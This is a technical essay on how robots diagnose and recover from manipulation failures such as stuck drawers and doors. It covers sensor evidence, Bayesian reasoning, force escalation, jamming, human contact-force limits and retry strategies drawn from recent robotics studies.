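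### Evidence that separates one cause from another

To identify the cause of a failure it has detected, a robot needs a sensor whose readings differ between the possible causes. Bonin and colleagues studied this with two simulated arms and a locked cabinet. One arm turned a key while the other pushed the door, which opened only if the push was hard enough while the key was turned. The researchers knew the cause of every failure in the 758 attempts, and they trained the same simple classifier on one sensor at a time.

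On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a classifier using the torque at the wrist of the key hand scored 0.97 at distinguishing a slipped key from a push that was too weak. One using the force sensor in the pushing hand scored 0.52. When the key hand turned too late, that force sensor gave the same readings as when the lock needed a harder push, so a robot relying on it would push harder even though this could not open the door. The positions and speeds of both arms' joints, which are easy to record, distinguished bad timing from weak pushing with a score of 0.99.

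Some causes could not be detected by any sensor. When the key hand was late, the push might also have been too weak, but the data recorded during the attempt could not be used to check this because the force the lock required was hidden. Bonin and colleagues calculated that even an ideal classifier would do no better than chance. The correct diagnosis was then "it could be either", and only another attempt could settle it.

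The researchers also asked a fairly small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL 8B, which hand had been late. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations identified the late hand almost perfectly. The model's yes-or-no answers scored from below chance to 0.98, depending on how they phrased the question. A planner built on such a model could therefore encode the right diagnosis internally and still give the wrong one.

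### Finding out how a door moves by pulling on it

A failed pull can also help a robot work out which way a door moves. In *Online Estimation and Manipulation of Articulated Objects*, Buchanan, Röfer and colleagues (2026) used a cabinet with four doors that look identical when closed. Two swing on hinges, one pulls out like a drawer and one slides sideways. A neural network first uses the robot's depth image to predict how each point on the door will move and how uncertain each prediction is. A person clicks on the place to grasp, and the robot starts to open the door in the predicted direction.

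If the force passes a set limit and the door has not moved, the robot treats the direction of the pull as impossible. In symbols, it assumes that

v · F = 0

where F is the force the door exerts on the hand and v is the direction in which the door can really move. The equation means that the two are at right angles. If pulling straight out gets nowhere, the door must slide left, right, up or down, and the network's uncertainty helps to determine which of these the robot tries first. As soon as the door begins to give, the movement of the hand becomes much better evidence than the original guess. When the researchers moved a box lid by hand with the robot's arm attached, half a degree of rotation was enough for a fairly good estimate of its direction.

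The robot opened the doors in 15 of 20 attempts, including the sliding door, which the team's previous system had failed to open. Gripper slips caused four of the five failures. The robot had no sensors in its fingertips, so it could not tell whether its gripper was sliding off the handle or the door was starting to open.

The equation also assumes that the door is free to move in some direction. A robot that applied it to a latched drawer would conclude from the failed pull that the drawer slides sideways, when in fact the robot had pulled in the right direction and the latch was holding the drawer shut. Buchanan and colleagues have automated the revision of beliefs about geometry, but their method does not determine whether something is blocking the door.

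Ghosh (2026), in *PhysVLMM*, proves that watching a part move without measuring the force is not enough to determine its friction, since a light drawer under a gentle pull and a stiff drawer under a strong one can move identically. Measuring the pull is much more informative but still leaves an ambiguity. For example, when a robot slowly opens a drawer that has a self-closing spring, it measures the sum of the friction and the spring force. Suppose the sum is 10 newtons. If friction is 7 newtons and the spring force is 3, the robot will have to push with 4 newtons to close the drawer. If friction is 3 newtons and the spring force is 7, the drawer will close by itself and the robot will have to hold it back with 4 newtons. The robot can therefore separate the two forces by measuring the force it applies in both directions.

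Ghosh's method keeps both possibilities open until there is enough evidence to tell them apart. When used to predict whether a given pull will keep a drawer moving, it can return "yes", "no" or "insufficient evidence". It also uses a pull on one drawer to update its force predictions for similar drawers nearby. On recordings from real homes, this reduced the typical error in those predictions from 56% to 42%, which is still large. The method leaves out latches and breakaway force, the force needed to start a stuck or latched part moving, so it cannot determine whether a drawer that does not move is stiff or latched.

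### Weighing the causes of a stuck drawer

A robot can compare causes of different kinds with Bayes' rule, which combines how likely each cause was beforehand with how well it predicts the evidence. For a cause c and two observations e₁ and e₂,

P(c | e₁, e₂) ∝ P(c) × P(e₁ | c) × P(e₂ | c)

The robot calculates the right-hand side for each cause and then divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1.

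Suppose the kitchen drawer has not opened, and the robot considers three explanations: friction, a latch, or a person leaning on it. The robot carries out a test action, a small, reversible movement made to learn about an object rather than to finish the task. It pulls slowly and gently, and the drawer creeps forward 3 millimetres. The robot then looks around with its camera and sees nobody. The numbers below are invented.

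| Cause | Prior probability | Chance of a 3 mm creep | Chance that the camera shows nobody | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.5130 | 0.974 |
| Latch | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.0114 | 0.022 |
| Person leaning | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |

Most of the evidence comes from the pull, which on its own gives probabilities of about 0.90 for friction, 0.02 for a latch and 0.08 for a person. The camera image then reduces the chance of a person to about one in 200. It barely affects the comparison between friction and a latch, because an empty kitchen is equally likely with either. Whether one in 200 is low enough depends on what the robot plans to do next and how badly it could hurt someone.

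This result depends on the assumed likelihoods. The 0.04 assumes a latch that holds the drawer tightly, but many child locks let a drawer open slightly before they catch. If the chance of a 3 mm creep with a latch were 0.4, the probability of a latch would be 0.18, not 0.022. The robot should also check that the drawer moved forward and that the gripper didn't just slide along the handle, since Buchanan and colleagues' robot confused the two.

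Multiplying the two likelihoods also assumes that the two observations are independent once the cause is fixed. This assumption fails if the person is a small child. The camera is more likely to miss a small child than an adult, and a child is also easier to pull against, so the two observations would occur together more often than the table implies. The calculation therefore understates the risk where a mistake would be worst.

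### When the true cause is not on the list

A more basic weakness is that Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed causes, even if they are all wrong. The table does not list the ladle that has tipped up behind the frame as a cause. If the ladle bends a little, it could also let the drawer creep 3 millimetres in an empty kitchen, and the robot would still put the probability of friction at 97%.

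The same problem can arise even when a robot only has to judge whether a door is open. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* (2026) describes a robot that classified each door as open or closed. The method became unreliable when a door was half open, because neither label was correct. Designers can fix this by having the robot estimate the door's angle instead, but no comparable measurement covers everything that might be wrong with a kitchen drawer.

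A robot can check which listed cause predicts the evidence best, and also whether any of them predicts it well. Suppose it now lets go of the handle and the drawer springs back to where it started. Friction would normally leave the drawer where it was, so we might give this observation a probability of 0.01 under friction, 0.05 under a latch and 0.3 under a person leaning. Updating the earlier result leaves friction well ahead, at about 0.80, but it is still a poor explanation, because the three causes together gave this outcome only about a 1.2% chance before it happened.

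This check repeats detection, using the list of causes to make the prediction. It also needs a threshold that accounts for how finely the robot measures, because any exact reading, such as a creep of 3.08 millimetres, is improbable under every cause. So the robot should compare the probability of what it observed with the probability of the results it would typically expect.

Another solution is to put "something else" on the list. If the robot had given it a probability of 0.05 before letting go, and assumed that an unknown cause would make the drawer spring back one time in five, "something else" would rise to 0.46 and friction would fall to 0.43. The robot would then have good reason to look behind the drawer front or ask someone. The one-in-five figure is a guess, because nobody can calculate what an unspecified cause would do. The robot will abandon good explanations at the first odd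 reading if engineers set the figure too high, and if they set it too low, it will behave more like the captain at Nagoya, who fitted each new sign of trouble into what he already believed.

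## When does more force help?

If friction is holding the kitchen drawer shut, the robot should pull harder. But many robot arms automatically pull harder when something holds them back, so a robot may do this before it has diagnosed the problem.

### How force rises without a decision

Many arms work by following a moving target. The controller compares x_ref, the position the hand should have reached by now, with x, its actual position, and pulls as if a spring connected the two:

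F = K × (x_ref − x)

K is the stiffness of this imaginary spring. In free air the hand keeps up with its target and the force stays small. If a stuck drawer holds the hand still while the target moves on, the force grows with the gap. With K = 500 N/m, a target 4 cm ahead of the hand produces a pull of 20 N, and one 10 cm ahead produces 50 N. If the target moves at 10 cm per second, the pull reaches 50 N after one second, without any check on whether the drawer needs that much force.

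Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *KPI*, saw this happen when a humanoid robot turned a hand winch to hoist a second robot off the ground. A general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, planned the motion. In one version of the system, it also chose the arm's stiffness, which the controller then kept fixed. At a point in the turn where the handle was hard to move, the hand stalled while its target kept moving around the circle. The pull then pointed increasingly across the handle's path instead of along it, until the hand went backwards.

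Wang and colleagues' controller, KPI, responds to a stall by slowing the target and stiffening the arm along the handle's path, while capping the force in other directions. It still pushes harder, but within limits the planner has set. With KPI, the robot completed all four turns of the winch in each of five trials, while two other controllers never got past half a turn.

The same study suggests that planners should specify forces and leave stiffness to the controller. The robot had to squeeze a box between its hands and lift it, with each hand's target set 10 cm beyond the point of contact. When the researchers gave the model this offset and asked for a stiffness, it output 500 N/m for a medium box and 600 N/m for a heavy one. Those values produce 50 and 60 N if the box doesn't deform, and the motors faulted. When they asked for a range of forces instead, the model gave 25–40 N for the medium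 box and 35–50 N for the heavy one, and the robot lifted both. The change in what the model specified may not fully explain the improvement, because in the second case KPI was also correcting the force throughout the lift.

A learned policy can have the same problem if its training rewards only accurate movement. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Force-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Sensorless Force Estimation for Wheeled-Legged Loco-Manipulation* that the usual position and velocity objectives ignore the forces a robot experiences. They gave their policy a running estimate of the force at the hand, which their robot used to open a spring-loaded door.

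### Friction, seals and breakaway force

More force helps when a part has a high breakaway force but otherwise works normally. Swollen wood, a magnetic seal or a detent (a sprung bump that keeps a drawer from drifting open) resists strongly at first and then gives way. *VidForce* (Mohiuddin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of a drawer with detents that took 34 to 39 N to start moving, then only 0.5 to 2 N for the rest of its 28 cm of travel. A robot would be wrong to give up on this drawer at 30 N, because a slightly harder pull would open it without damage.

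VidForce is a system that watches a video of a person opening something and predicts the path a robot's gripper should follow and the force it will need at each moment. Mohiuddin and colleagues tested it on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. They also tried adding a constant pull to the arm's spring-like control, and raised it step by step:

| Object | Constant pull | Distance opened | Result |
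|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 1 N | 2.1 cm | Did not open |
| Drawer | 4 N | 5 cm | Did not open |
| Drawer | 8 N | 22.2 cm | Opened |
| Oven door | 5 N | 2.3 cm | Did not open |
| Oven door | 10 N | 2.3 cm | Did not open |
| Oven door | 20 N | 2.7 cm | Did not open |
| Oven door | 40 N | 3.2 cm | Gripper stuck in the oven |
| Oven door | 50 N | 24 cm | Opened, then closed again |
| Oven door | 60 N | 19.9 cm | Opened until a force limit stopped the robot |

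Increasing the pull on the oven door from 20 to 40 N moved it another half a centimetre but left the robot's gripper stuck. The door did open at 50 N, but the robot could not have predicted from the results up to 40 N whether it was about to open the door or break something.

In the main trials, Spot opened the oven door in eight of nine attempts with the predicted force profile and in none of nine with a constant 20 N. This comparison is biased toward the profile, because 20 N had already failed in the calibration test. The runs at 50 and 60 N are a fairer comparison, although there were only three. They moved the door, but none left it open without triggering the force limit. On the drawer, a well-chosen constant force did about as well as the profile. The drawer also opened when the robot followed the path with no added force, although a 4 N pull had failed earlier, so 8 N is only a rough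 estimate of its breakaway force.

The robot also pulled harder than its constant-force settings. In the runs at 20 N, the largest force at the gripper averaged 61 N, because the arm's imaginary spring added to the pull as the hand fell behind. The successful runs with the profile peaked only slightly higher, at 67 N. The timing and direction of the force probably explain the difference in results. An oven door swings down as it opens, so once the hand is stuck and the target has moved on, the spring pulls increasingly downwards. Spot's arm was also five times as stiff across the path as along it. Much of the 61 N may therefore have strained the hinges without helping to open the door, much as the humanoid's pull on the winch was misdirected.

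### What happens after the part moves

The force that frees a drawer is usually far more than it takes to keep the drawer moving. If the robot keeps pulling just as hard, the surplus accelerates the drawer. The energy the drawer gains is

E = ∫ (F − F_req) ds

where F is the pull, F_req is the force needed to keep the drawer moving and s is the distance it has travelled. Suppose the robot pulls at 20 N and the moving drawer needs only 5 N. The surplus is 15 N, so the drawer gains 0.15 joules with every centimetre. Mohiuddin and colleagues cite a limit of 0.49 joules on the energy that a moving part may transfer to a person's hand, from a safety specification for factory robots. The drawer reaches it after

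0.49 J ÷ 15 N ≈ 0.033 m

or about 3.3 cm. A drawer weighing 4 kg would by then be moving at half a metre per second.

The arm's imaginary spring can make this worse. When the drawer comes free, the hand accelerates toward its target, and the motors can supply up to ½ × K × (x_ref − x)² of energy. With a stiffness K of 500 N/m and a gap x_ref − x of 10 cm, that is 2.5 joules, five times the limit, although friction and damping absorb some of it.

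Mohiuddin and colleagues simulated a 4 kg drawer with a breakaway force of 36 N. With a compliant arm and a constant pull at the peak force, the drawer hit its end stop with 1.14 joules and squeezed a model hand in the gap with 272 N. With a force that started high and then dropped, the drawer reached the stop with almost no energy and squeezed the hand with 39 N. When they applied the same forces in random orders, the drawer still opened, but it hit the stop with 0.43 joules on average. Even with the high-then-low profile, the drawer squeezed the hand with 143 N when it held a loose 35 kg block, and a robot can't see from outside how heavy the contents are.

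The result also depends on whether the robot lowers its pull as time passes or as the door or drawer moves. The researchers tested VidForce's predicted force profiles in simulations of 48 real openings and closings of doors and drawers. When the simulated robot varied its force over time, it completed 83% of the movements, and no impact exceeded the limit of 0.49 joules. A constant pull at the predicted peak completed all of them, but 12% exceeded the limit. When the robot varied its force by how far the part had moved, it completed 96%, with impacts as gentle as with the time-based profiles. A time-based profile lowers the force on schedule even if the door is still shut. In the real trials, Spot used time-based profiles and did not adjust its pull to the forces it measured, except to stop.

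### When pulling harder only tightens the drawer

Some drawers will not open however hard the robot pulls, even though nothing is blocking them. If a one-armed robot pulls on the right-hand handle of a wide wooden drawer with two handles, the drawer twists slightly in its frame until it presses against the guides at two diagonally opposite corners.

Let F be the pull, a its distance from the drawer's centreline and L the length of drawer still inside the guides. The pull has a turning effect of F × a. The guides push back on the two corners with equal and opposite sideways forces N, which must cancel that turning effect:

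N × L = F × a, so N = F × a / L

Each corner can resist sliding with a friction force of up to μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction. The two corners together can therefore resist with up to

2μN = 2μ × F × a / L

The drawer locks if this is at least as large as the pull itself. F then cancels from both sides, which leaves

a ≥ L / (2μ)

Whether a drawer jams in its guides does not depend on how hard it is pulled, because pulling twice as hard presses its corners twice as hard against the guides and doubles the friction.

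Suppose the drawer is 40 cm deep, the handle is 25 cm off centre and μ is 0.5, which is plausible for dry wood. With the drawer closed, the limit L / (2μ) is 40 cm, which is more than the handle's offset, so the drawer can move. But L shrinks as the drawer opens, and at 15 cm open, L and the limit are both 25 cm. The limit now equals the offset, so the drawer locks.

The robot would notice the force rising before then. If the drawer has an ordinary resistance R, say 4 N when pulled in the middle, the off-centre pull has to exceed

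F = R / (1 − 2μa/L)

The required force is about 11 N at the start and 24 N after 10 cm, and after 15 cm no pull on one handle would move the drawer. Friction really is the cause, so a robot that had diagnosed it would find its diagnosis confirmed each time a harder pull worked, until the drawer locked. Moving the hand to the middle, or pulling both handles at once, would bring the force back to 4 N. Waxing the runners would also help. If μ were 0.2, the drawer would not lock until only 10 cm of it remained inside.

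Engineers worked out this mechanism for robots that push pegs into holes. Whitney (2004), in the MIT lecture notes *Rigid Part Mating*, separates two ways a peg can stick when it touches the hole at two points. In jamming, the robot applies force in the wrong direction or at the wrong place, so friction cancels it. Under Whitney's condition, if the robot applies no sideways force, a peg of radius r at depth l jams once the turning effect divided by r × F reaches λ = l / (2rμ). A pull at distance a has a turning effect of F × a, so the radius cancels and the condition becomes a = l / (2μ), the same as for the drawer.

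Wedging is worse because the part can stay stuck after the robot lets go. The two contact forces point almost straight at each other and squeeze the part between them, and Whitney notes that no insertion force will free it. A peg can wedge if, when it makes contact at two points, its tilt exceeds c / μ, where c is the clearance as a fraction of the hole's width. For a drawer with 4 mm of play in an 80 cm opening, and μ again at 0.5, the limit is only 0.6 degrees.

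Whitney's analysis covers inserting parts, but opening a drawer is closer to removing one. Goli et al. (2024) report in *Jamming problems and the effects of compliance in dual peg hole disassembly* that removal has been studied less than insertion, but that the same two problems occur and can damage both the parts and the robot. Lim (2022), in *On disengaging a peg from a hole*, describes jamming as easy to fix by changing the direction of the force.

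### Force that works by breaking something

Enough force will open a drawer even if a child lock holds it shut or a ladle is caught behind the frame, because something eventually bends or snaps. A robot that judges success by whether the drawer is open would count both cases as successes.

The robot also can't choose which part breaks. Its pull passes through the gripper, the handle, the handle's screws, the drawer front and the latch before it reaches the cabinet, and each carries roughly the same load. If the latch can hold 150 N and the screws only 90 N, pulling harder tears off the handle and leaves the drawer locked. Sometimes the robot itself fails first, as it did when the humanoid's motors faulted under the box.

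Breaking something also releases the drawer when the pull is strongest and nothing is left to resist it. If a lock snaps under a 100 N pull, the drawer can gain 0.49 joules of kinetic energy within about half a centimetre.

The drawer can creep forward because it is overcoming friction or because the ladle is bending. Friction becomes more likely if the force then levels off or falls, since a ladle that is still bending will resist more as the drawer advances. But metal that has started to buckle can also resist less, so a falling force doesn't rule out damage.

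### Force limits near people

Robots that share a factory floor with people have to keep accidental contact within set limits. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, gives maximum forces and pressures for 29 places on the body. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* that the limits are meant to keep unintended contact from going beyond the onset of pain and to prevent even slight injuries. For a hand, Mohiuddin and colleagues give the limits as 140 N of clamping force and the 0.49 joules mentioned above.

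Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, show how the force and energy limits are related. People tolerate more force in a brief impact than in a sustained squeeze, so the specification at least doubles the force limits for contacts shorter than half a second. It then treats flesh as a spring of stiffness k, which can absorb

U = F² / (2k)

before the force reaches F. Mohiuddin and colleagues' model hand has a stiffness of 75 N per millimetre. With F at 280 N, twice the clamping limit, the formula gives 0.52 joules, close to the official figure. The doubled force applies only to the impact. A drawer that traps someone's fingers and keeps pressing has to meet the lower limit.

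ISO (2025), the international standards body, moved most of the specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications. The contact limits were unchanged, as Zanella and colleagues point out, but they are in an annex that ISO labels informative, so they are guidance rather than requirements.

These limits don't cover a robot in a home kitchen, because ISO 10218-2 excludes consumer products for household use and assumes that the people nearby are working adults. Its companion standard for robots also excludes domestic products, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026). A manufacturer could adopt the limits voluntarily, but the main pain study behind them tested 100 healthy adults, so they are a poor guide to what is safe for a toddler with a hand in the drawer.

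Even for adults, Behrens and colleagues describe most of the specification's limits as preliminary, because they come from unverified data in earlier literature. They tested 112 people by slowly pinching them or hitting them with a pendulum, increasing the load until it became slightly painful, and found that men's and women's pain thresholds differ in some parts of the body. In another experiment, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, pain began below the specification's limits, and the most that people could bear was above them. A robot that stays within the limits may therefore still hurt some people. The thresholds have been under revision since June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN.

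These limits protect people, not furniture. The clamping limit for a hand is 140 N, more than twice the largest constant pull in Spot's oven tests and over 17 times the pull that opened the drawer. A robot could stay well below that limit and still tear the front off a drawer, so it needs a separate limit for the object and should obey whichever is lower.

### Conditions for pulling harder

Before a robot pulls harder on a stuck drawer, it should have a diagnosis that implies more force will work. "Friction" is too vague, since a drawer jammed by an off-centre pull is also held by friction. The diagnosis should include roughly how much force the drawer will need and what should happen when the robot applies it. For example, if the robot knows that the drawer took 8 N last week, that the weather has been damp and that its hand is in the middle of the front, it might predict that the drawer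 will start to move at about 12 N and then slide with about 3 N.

The robot can also use that prediction to cap its force. Some systems use a fixed cap. *ForceHarness* (2026), which lets general-purpose models control a robot through force-sensing tools, limits the force they can request to 20 N, and *CaPtain* (2026) describes a robot that stops whenever the force passes 60 N. Fixed caps are useful as a last defence, but no single one suits every door and drawer. Mohiuddin and colleagues instead stopped Spot at about 1.3 times the highest force in its plan, which would be about 16 N for the drawer that should need 12 N.

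A margin of 1.3 leaves little room for bad predictions. In tests on kitchen videos, VidForce predicted that a dishwasher door would need 38 N, while a luggage scale measured 49 N. The cap would have been 49.5 N, barely enough. VidForce overestimated the force for six identical-looking sideboard drawers, predicting 16 to 19 N when they took between 9.6 and 14.4 N. A cap based on those predictions would have allowed more than 20 N on every drawer. A robot that has opened a drawer before should use its own measurements to set the cap.

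A robot should increase its force gradually. *Dreaming the Sound of Contact* (2026) reports that when a robot's target force jumped from zero to 10 or 15 N at first contact, the real force could overshoot to 20 N and trigger a safety stop. This did not happen when the target rose gradually. Slow pulls may also need less force. In the recordings that Mohiuddin and colleagues used, drawers took more force to break free when people opened them faster, even after allowing for how far each drawer travelled. But people chose their own speeds, so the drawers they pulled fast may have differed in other ways.

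A robot arm that measures force can still press too hard. In *URF* (2026), one policy pressed on a rigid surface through a controller that turned force readings into corrections of the hand's position. In every trial, the corrections overshot and the force swung repeatedly between almost nothing and nearly 50 N until the robot shut down. A latched drawer is also rigid, so engineers should test their controller on one before relying on it to keep the force under a limit.

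Rules that stop a stalled hand can conflict with a slow pull. The robot in *CaPtain* gives up on a push or slide if its hand is under load but moves less than 2 mm in half a second. This default guards well against accidental escalation, but a robot deliberately building up to 12 N over several seconds will also be under load and hardly moving. The robot should suspend the rule only for that pull, and only up to the force cap.

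Finally, the robot should release its extra force as soon as the drawer moves. ForceHarness can detect this as a drop in resistance, which it registers when the force falls below 65% of a recent peak while the hand is moving. Suppose the 4 kg drawer breaks free at 12 N and then needs only 3 N, and the robot detects the movement after 3 mm. If the robot takes another tenth of a second to ease off, the drawer will have gained about 0.23 joules. If it takes two tenths, the drawer will have gained 0.64 joules, which is over the limit for a hand. A language-model planner is much too slow for this, so the arm's own controller has to release the force. The controller also has to move x_ref back to the hand, or the imaginary spring will keep pulling.

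If the drawer has not moved at 16 N, the prediction was wrong. The robot should ease off and treat the failed pull as evidence against simple friction. If it raised the cap to 20 N and then 25 N, it would no longer be testing the diagnosis, and the force would escalate in the way the cap was meant to prevent.

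## When should the agent try another way?

If a pull at its force cap fails, a robot still has three options that need no extra force. It can let go of the handle, grip it again and repeat the same pull. It can change how it pulls, for example by moving its hand to the middle of the front or lifting slightly. Or it can change the plan, which engineers call replanning, perhaps by taking a clean spoon from the dishwasher instead. Research papers often call all three "recovery", although each fixes a different problem.

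Repeating a pull helps if the gripper slipped. Changing the grip, angle or direction helps if the object works but moves differently than the robot expected, as with a cupboard door that slides instead of swinging. The robot needs a new plan if the object is missing, in use or too dirty to use, because pulling differently won't fix that.

### When repeating an action works

Repeating an action helps only if something might be different the next time. If a robot fails to open a drawer, a second pull may work because the gripper lands a few millimetres to one side, or because a person who was leaning on the drawer has moved. If a latch is holding the drawer shut, repeating the same pull will not open it.

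The robot usually doesn't know which situation it is in, but each failure gives it some evidence. Suppose that the drawer is latched with probability q, and that if it isn't, each pull works with probability p because the grip sometimes slips. After k failures, Bayes' rule gives

P(latched | k failures) = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^k)

With the invented values q = 0.3 and p = 0.5, the results are:

| Failed pulls so far | Probability of a latch | Chance that the next pull works |
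|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.06 |

A second pull is still worth trying, but a fifth usually isn't. The formula also assumes that each slip is independent of the last. A robot with a badly aligned camera will miss the handle by the same distance every time, so it should switch to another method sooner.

### Recovering from a missed grasp

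Missed grasps are useful for comparing retries with changes of method, because robots miss often and can detect a miss fairly easily. Many VLAs continue the task anyway. In *FoRe*, Peng, Liao and colleagues (2026) observed VLAs that failed to pick up an object and then moved the empty gripper to the destination. They suggest this happens because the successful demonstrations used to train these models always showed an arm in that position carrying something, and included few examples of trying again.

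When the gripper should be holding something but the force on it falls to almost nothing, the FoRe system hands control to a separate policy trained for retries. On a real arm with a suction gripper, FoRe raised the success rate of a small vision-language-action model (VLA) from 26.7% to 51.7%, and that of a stronger one, π0.5, from 48.3% to 70.0%.

Peng and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. On simulated suction tasks, the small VLA succeeded 87.6% of the time with all of FoRe and 76.2% with retries switched off. When the robot retried with its ordinary grasping policy, it succeeded 82.4% of the time. About half of the benefit of retrying therefore came from trying again with the same policy, which suggests that many of the misses were partly due to chance. The rest came from training the robot to retry.

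FoRe only notices a lost grasp after the gripper has touched something, so it is little help to a robot that misses the object completely. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAct*, designed a system for these complete misses, though they have tested it only in simulation. ProbeAct registers an empty grasp if the gripper closes all the way, or if the hand rises while the object stays where it was. After the first miss, it backs the arm away and lets the VLA try again. If the VLA misses again in the same area, ProbeAct puts a spherical no-go zone around the spot. If c is the centre of the zone and r its radius, the hand's position x must satisfy

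‖x − c‖² ≥ r²

ProbeAct then alters the VLA's movements as little as it can while keeping the hand out of the zone.

Steering the hand away makes sense because repeating a failed attempt would probably send it back to the same wrong place. Zhang and colleagues ran 300 episodes with rearranged objects. In the failed episodes, the gripper first closed 34.9 cm from the object on average. Yet the researchers could read the object's position from the VLA's internal activations with an error of only about 10 cm. The model contained much more accurate information about the position than its movements reflected.

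ProbeAct raised the VLA's overall success rate from 69.6% to 74.1%. The largest gains came when the researchers had changed the robot's starting posture or the camera's viewpoint. But a correction can spoil an attempt that would have worked. In one set of 2,591 tasks, the VLA succeeded with or without ProbeAct in 1,643, failed either way in 724, and succeeded only with ProbeAct in 151. The other 73 are presumably tasks that the VLA completed only without ProbeAct, which would mean that ProbeAct lost about one success for every two it gained.

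A no-go zone is useful when the object is somewhere else, but with a stuck drawer it would keep the robot's hand away from the only handle.

*CARE* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot either adjust its hand before the gripper closes or redo a step that has already failed. A monitor uses camera images and estimated depth to check how the gripper, object and target line up, then picks an instruction from a list that a language model wrote at the start of the task. In tests on four tasks with a real two-armed robot, CARE raised the average success rate of the VLA π0 from 30.8% to 50.0%.

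Most benchmarks start with everything in order, so a robot can score well without having to recover from a failure. Xiao and colleagues therefore built FSR-Bench, which has 36 scenarios that start the robot in the middle of a failure. A single correction is usually enough in the easy ones, such as a missed grasp or a misplaced object. In the hard ones, an object may have tipped over or another object may be in the way. π0 recovered from 38.8% of the easy failures by itself and 57.2% with CARE. On the hard failures, it improved only from 15.8% to 21.2%. Both versions had trained on the same examples of corrections.

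An alternative to CARE is rollback, in which the robot returns to the end of the previous step and repeats the one that failed. On three simulated tasks, π0 averaged 39.7% without help, 45.7% with rollback and 64.0% with CARE. This comparison overstates the benefit of changing method, because here only the CARE version had trained on corrections. Still, repeating the step helped little, as one would expect if many of the failures weren't due to chance.

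### Remembering what has failed

To avoid repeating a failed attempt, a robot has to remember it. A drawer looks the same before and after an unsuccessful pull, so a policy given only the current camera image has no basis for changing its action.

Xu, Li and Ye (2026), in *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, gave a robot a written memory. A planner reads its previous note and the current image, updates the note, and sends the vision-language-action model (VLA) its next instruction. After a failed grasp, the planner could record that the object was not secure and send the VLA an instruction to reopen the gripper and try again. Without the notes, the robot sometimes stayed stuck until time ran out.

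The evidence from the real robot is weak. It picked up a block in 10 of 20 trials without the memory and 11 of 20 with it. The benefit was larger in a longer simulated task, sorting a package, where the average success rate across the stages rose from 41.7% to 63.9%. Much of that gain seems to have come from the robot skipping fewer steps. But memory did not make the robot more skilful. In another simulation, it identified that it had to press a button on a radio but pressed it in only 10% of trials.

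For the kitchen drawer, a note such as "pulled straight from the middle, up to 16 N, no movement" would be more useful than "the drawer did not open", which is too vague to help much. With the detailed note, the planner would know which attempt not to repeat and could more easily recognise when the same pull is worth another try, for instance after somebody has moved away from the drawer.

### Doors that open the other way

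Door handles are a good test of switching methods because they turn and move in only a few ways. In *DoorBot*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested a two-armed wheeled robot on 20 doors and cabinets in eight university buildings. The robot used the current in its arm motors as a cheap substitute for a force sensor. If a lever resisted strongly, the robot turned it the other way. After the handle turned, the robot moved back slightly to detect whether the door needed a push or a pull. If the gripper missed the handle, the robot approached the door again.

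To measure how much this feedback helped, Wang and colleagues ran the robot on five of the doors without it. The robot had to guess which way to turn the handle and whether to push or pull, and it stopped if it got stuck. It opened the doors in 10 of 25 attempts, compared with 25 of 25 when it could feel its mistakes and change direction. Looking at the door was a poor substitute for this feedback, since Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2024, could tell push doors from pull doors only 65% of the time.

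Across all 20 settings, DoorBot succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 50% for a version in which Gemini chose both the steps and the grasp points. This larger comparison is weaker evidence for trying another way, because most of the improvement came from better grasps. Success reached 86% when Gemini planned the steps but DoorBot's own model chose the grasp points. DoorBot also could not recover from some failures. No version opened a door with a C-shaped bar, and large areas of glass disrupted the depth camera's readings.

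Strong resistance can also mean that the door is locked, as Wang and colleagues point out. The robot can easily check by turning the handle the other way. If the handle resists in both directions, a lock becomes more likely, and the robot should stop switching back and forth.

Calvert tested a different kind of recovery with a humanoid called Alex in March 2026. As Alex tried to open a door, a person repeatedly pulled or held it shut, and the robot's hand slipped off the lever four times. After each slip, Alex gripped and turned the lever again, and the fifth attempt worked. The person then stood in the doorway, and Alex waited for them to move before walking through. The run took about 65 seconds, compared with 45 for an undisturbed run.

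In other tests, Alex walked up to and opened a push door 11 times in a row and a pull door 12 times in a row. Another humanoid opened a door 32 times in a row from a standing start. These results are encouraging, but each test used a single laboratory door, and the robots did not walk through it. Even a robot that failed one time in ten would have a 28% chance of opening a door 12 times in a row.

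Alex's retries worked because the person eventually let go. That was the point of the experiment, but someone at home who pulls a door shut four times probably wants it shut. A robot that treats every slip as a bad grip will keep struggling against that person.

### Objects that are in use or dirty

Sometimes a robot can carry out an action but should do something else first. *ADAPT* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents DynAfford, a benchmark built around this problem using simulated tasks in kitchens and bathrooms. In about half of the tasks, the instruction refers to an object that the robot can't use yet, without mentioning the problem. A microwave may already be running, somebody may have used the plate, or a cloth may be dirty.

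ADAPT is a module that engineers can add to an existing planner. Before the planner acts on an object that is known to be unusable at times, ADAPT compares the current camera image with two reference pictures, one of a usable object and one of an unusable one. If the object looks unusable, a language model suggests what to do, and the planner returns to the postponed action afterwards. If a microwave is running, the robot waits and checks it from time to time, because the microwave will become free on its own. If a cloth is dirty, waiting won't help, so the robot puts down anything it is carrying and washes the cloth.

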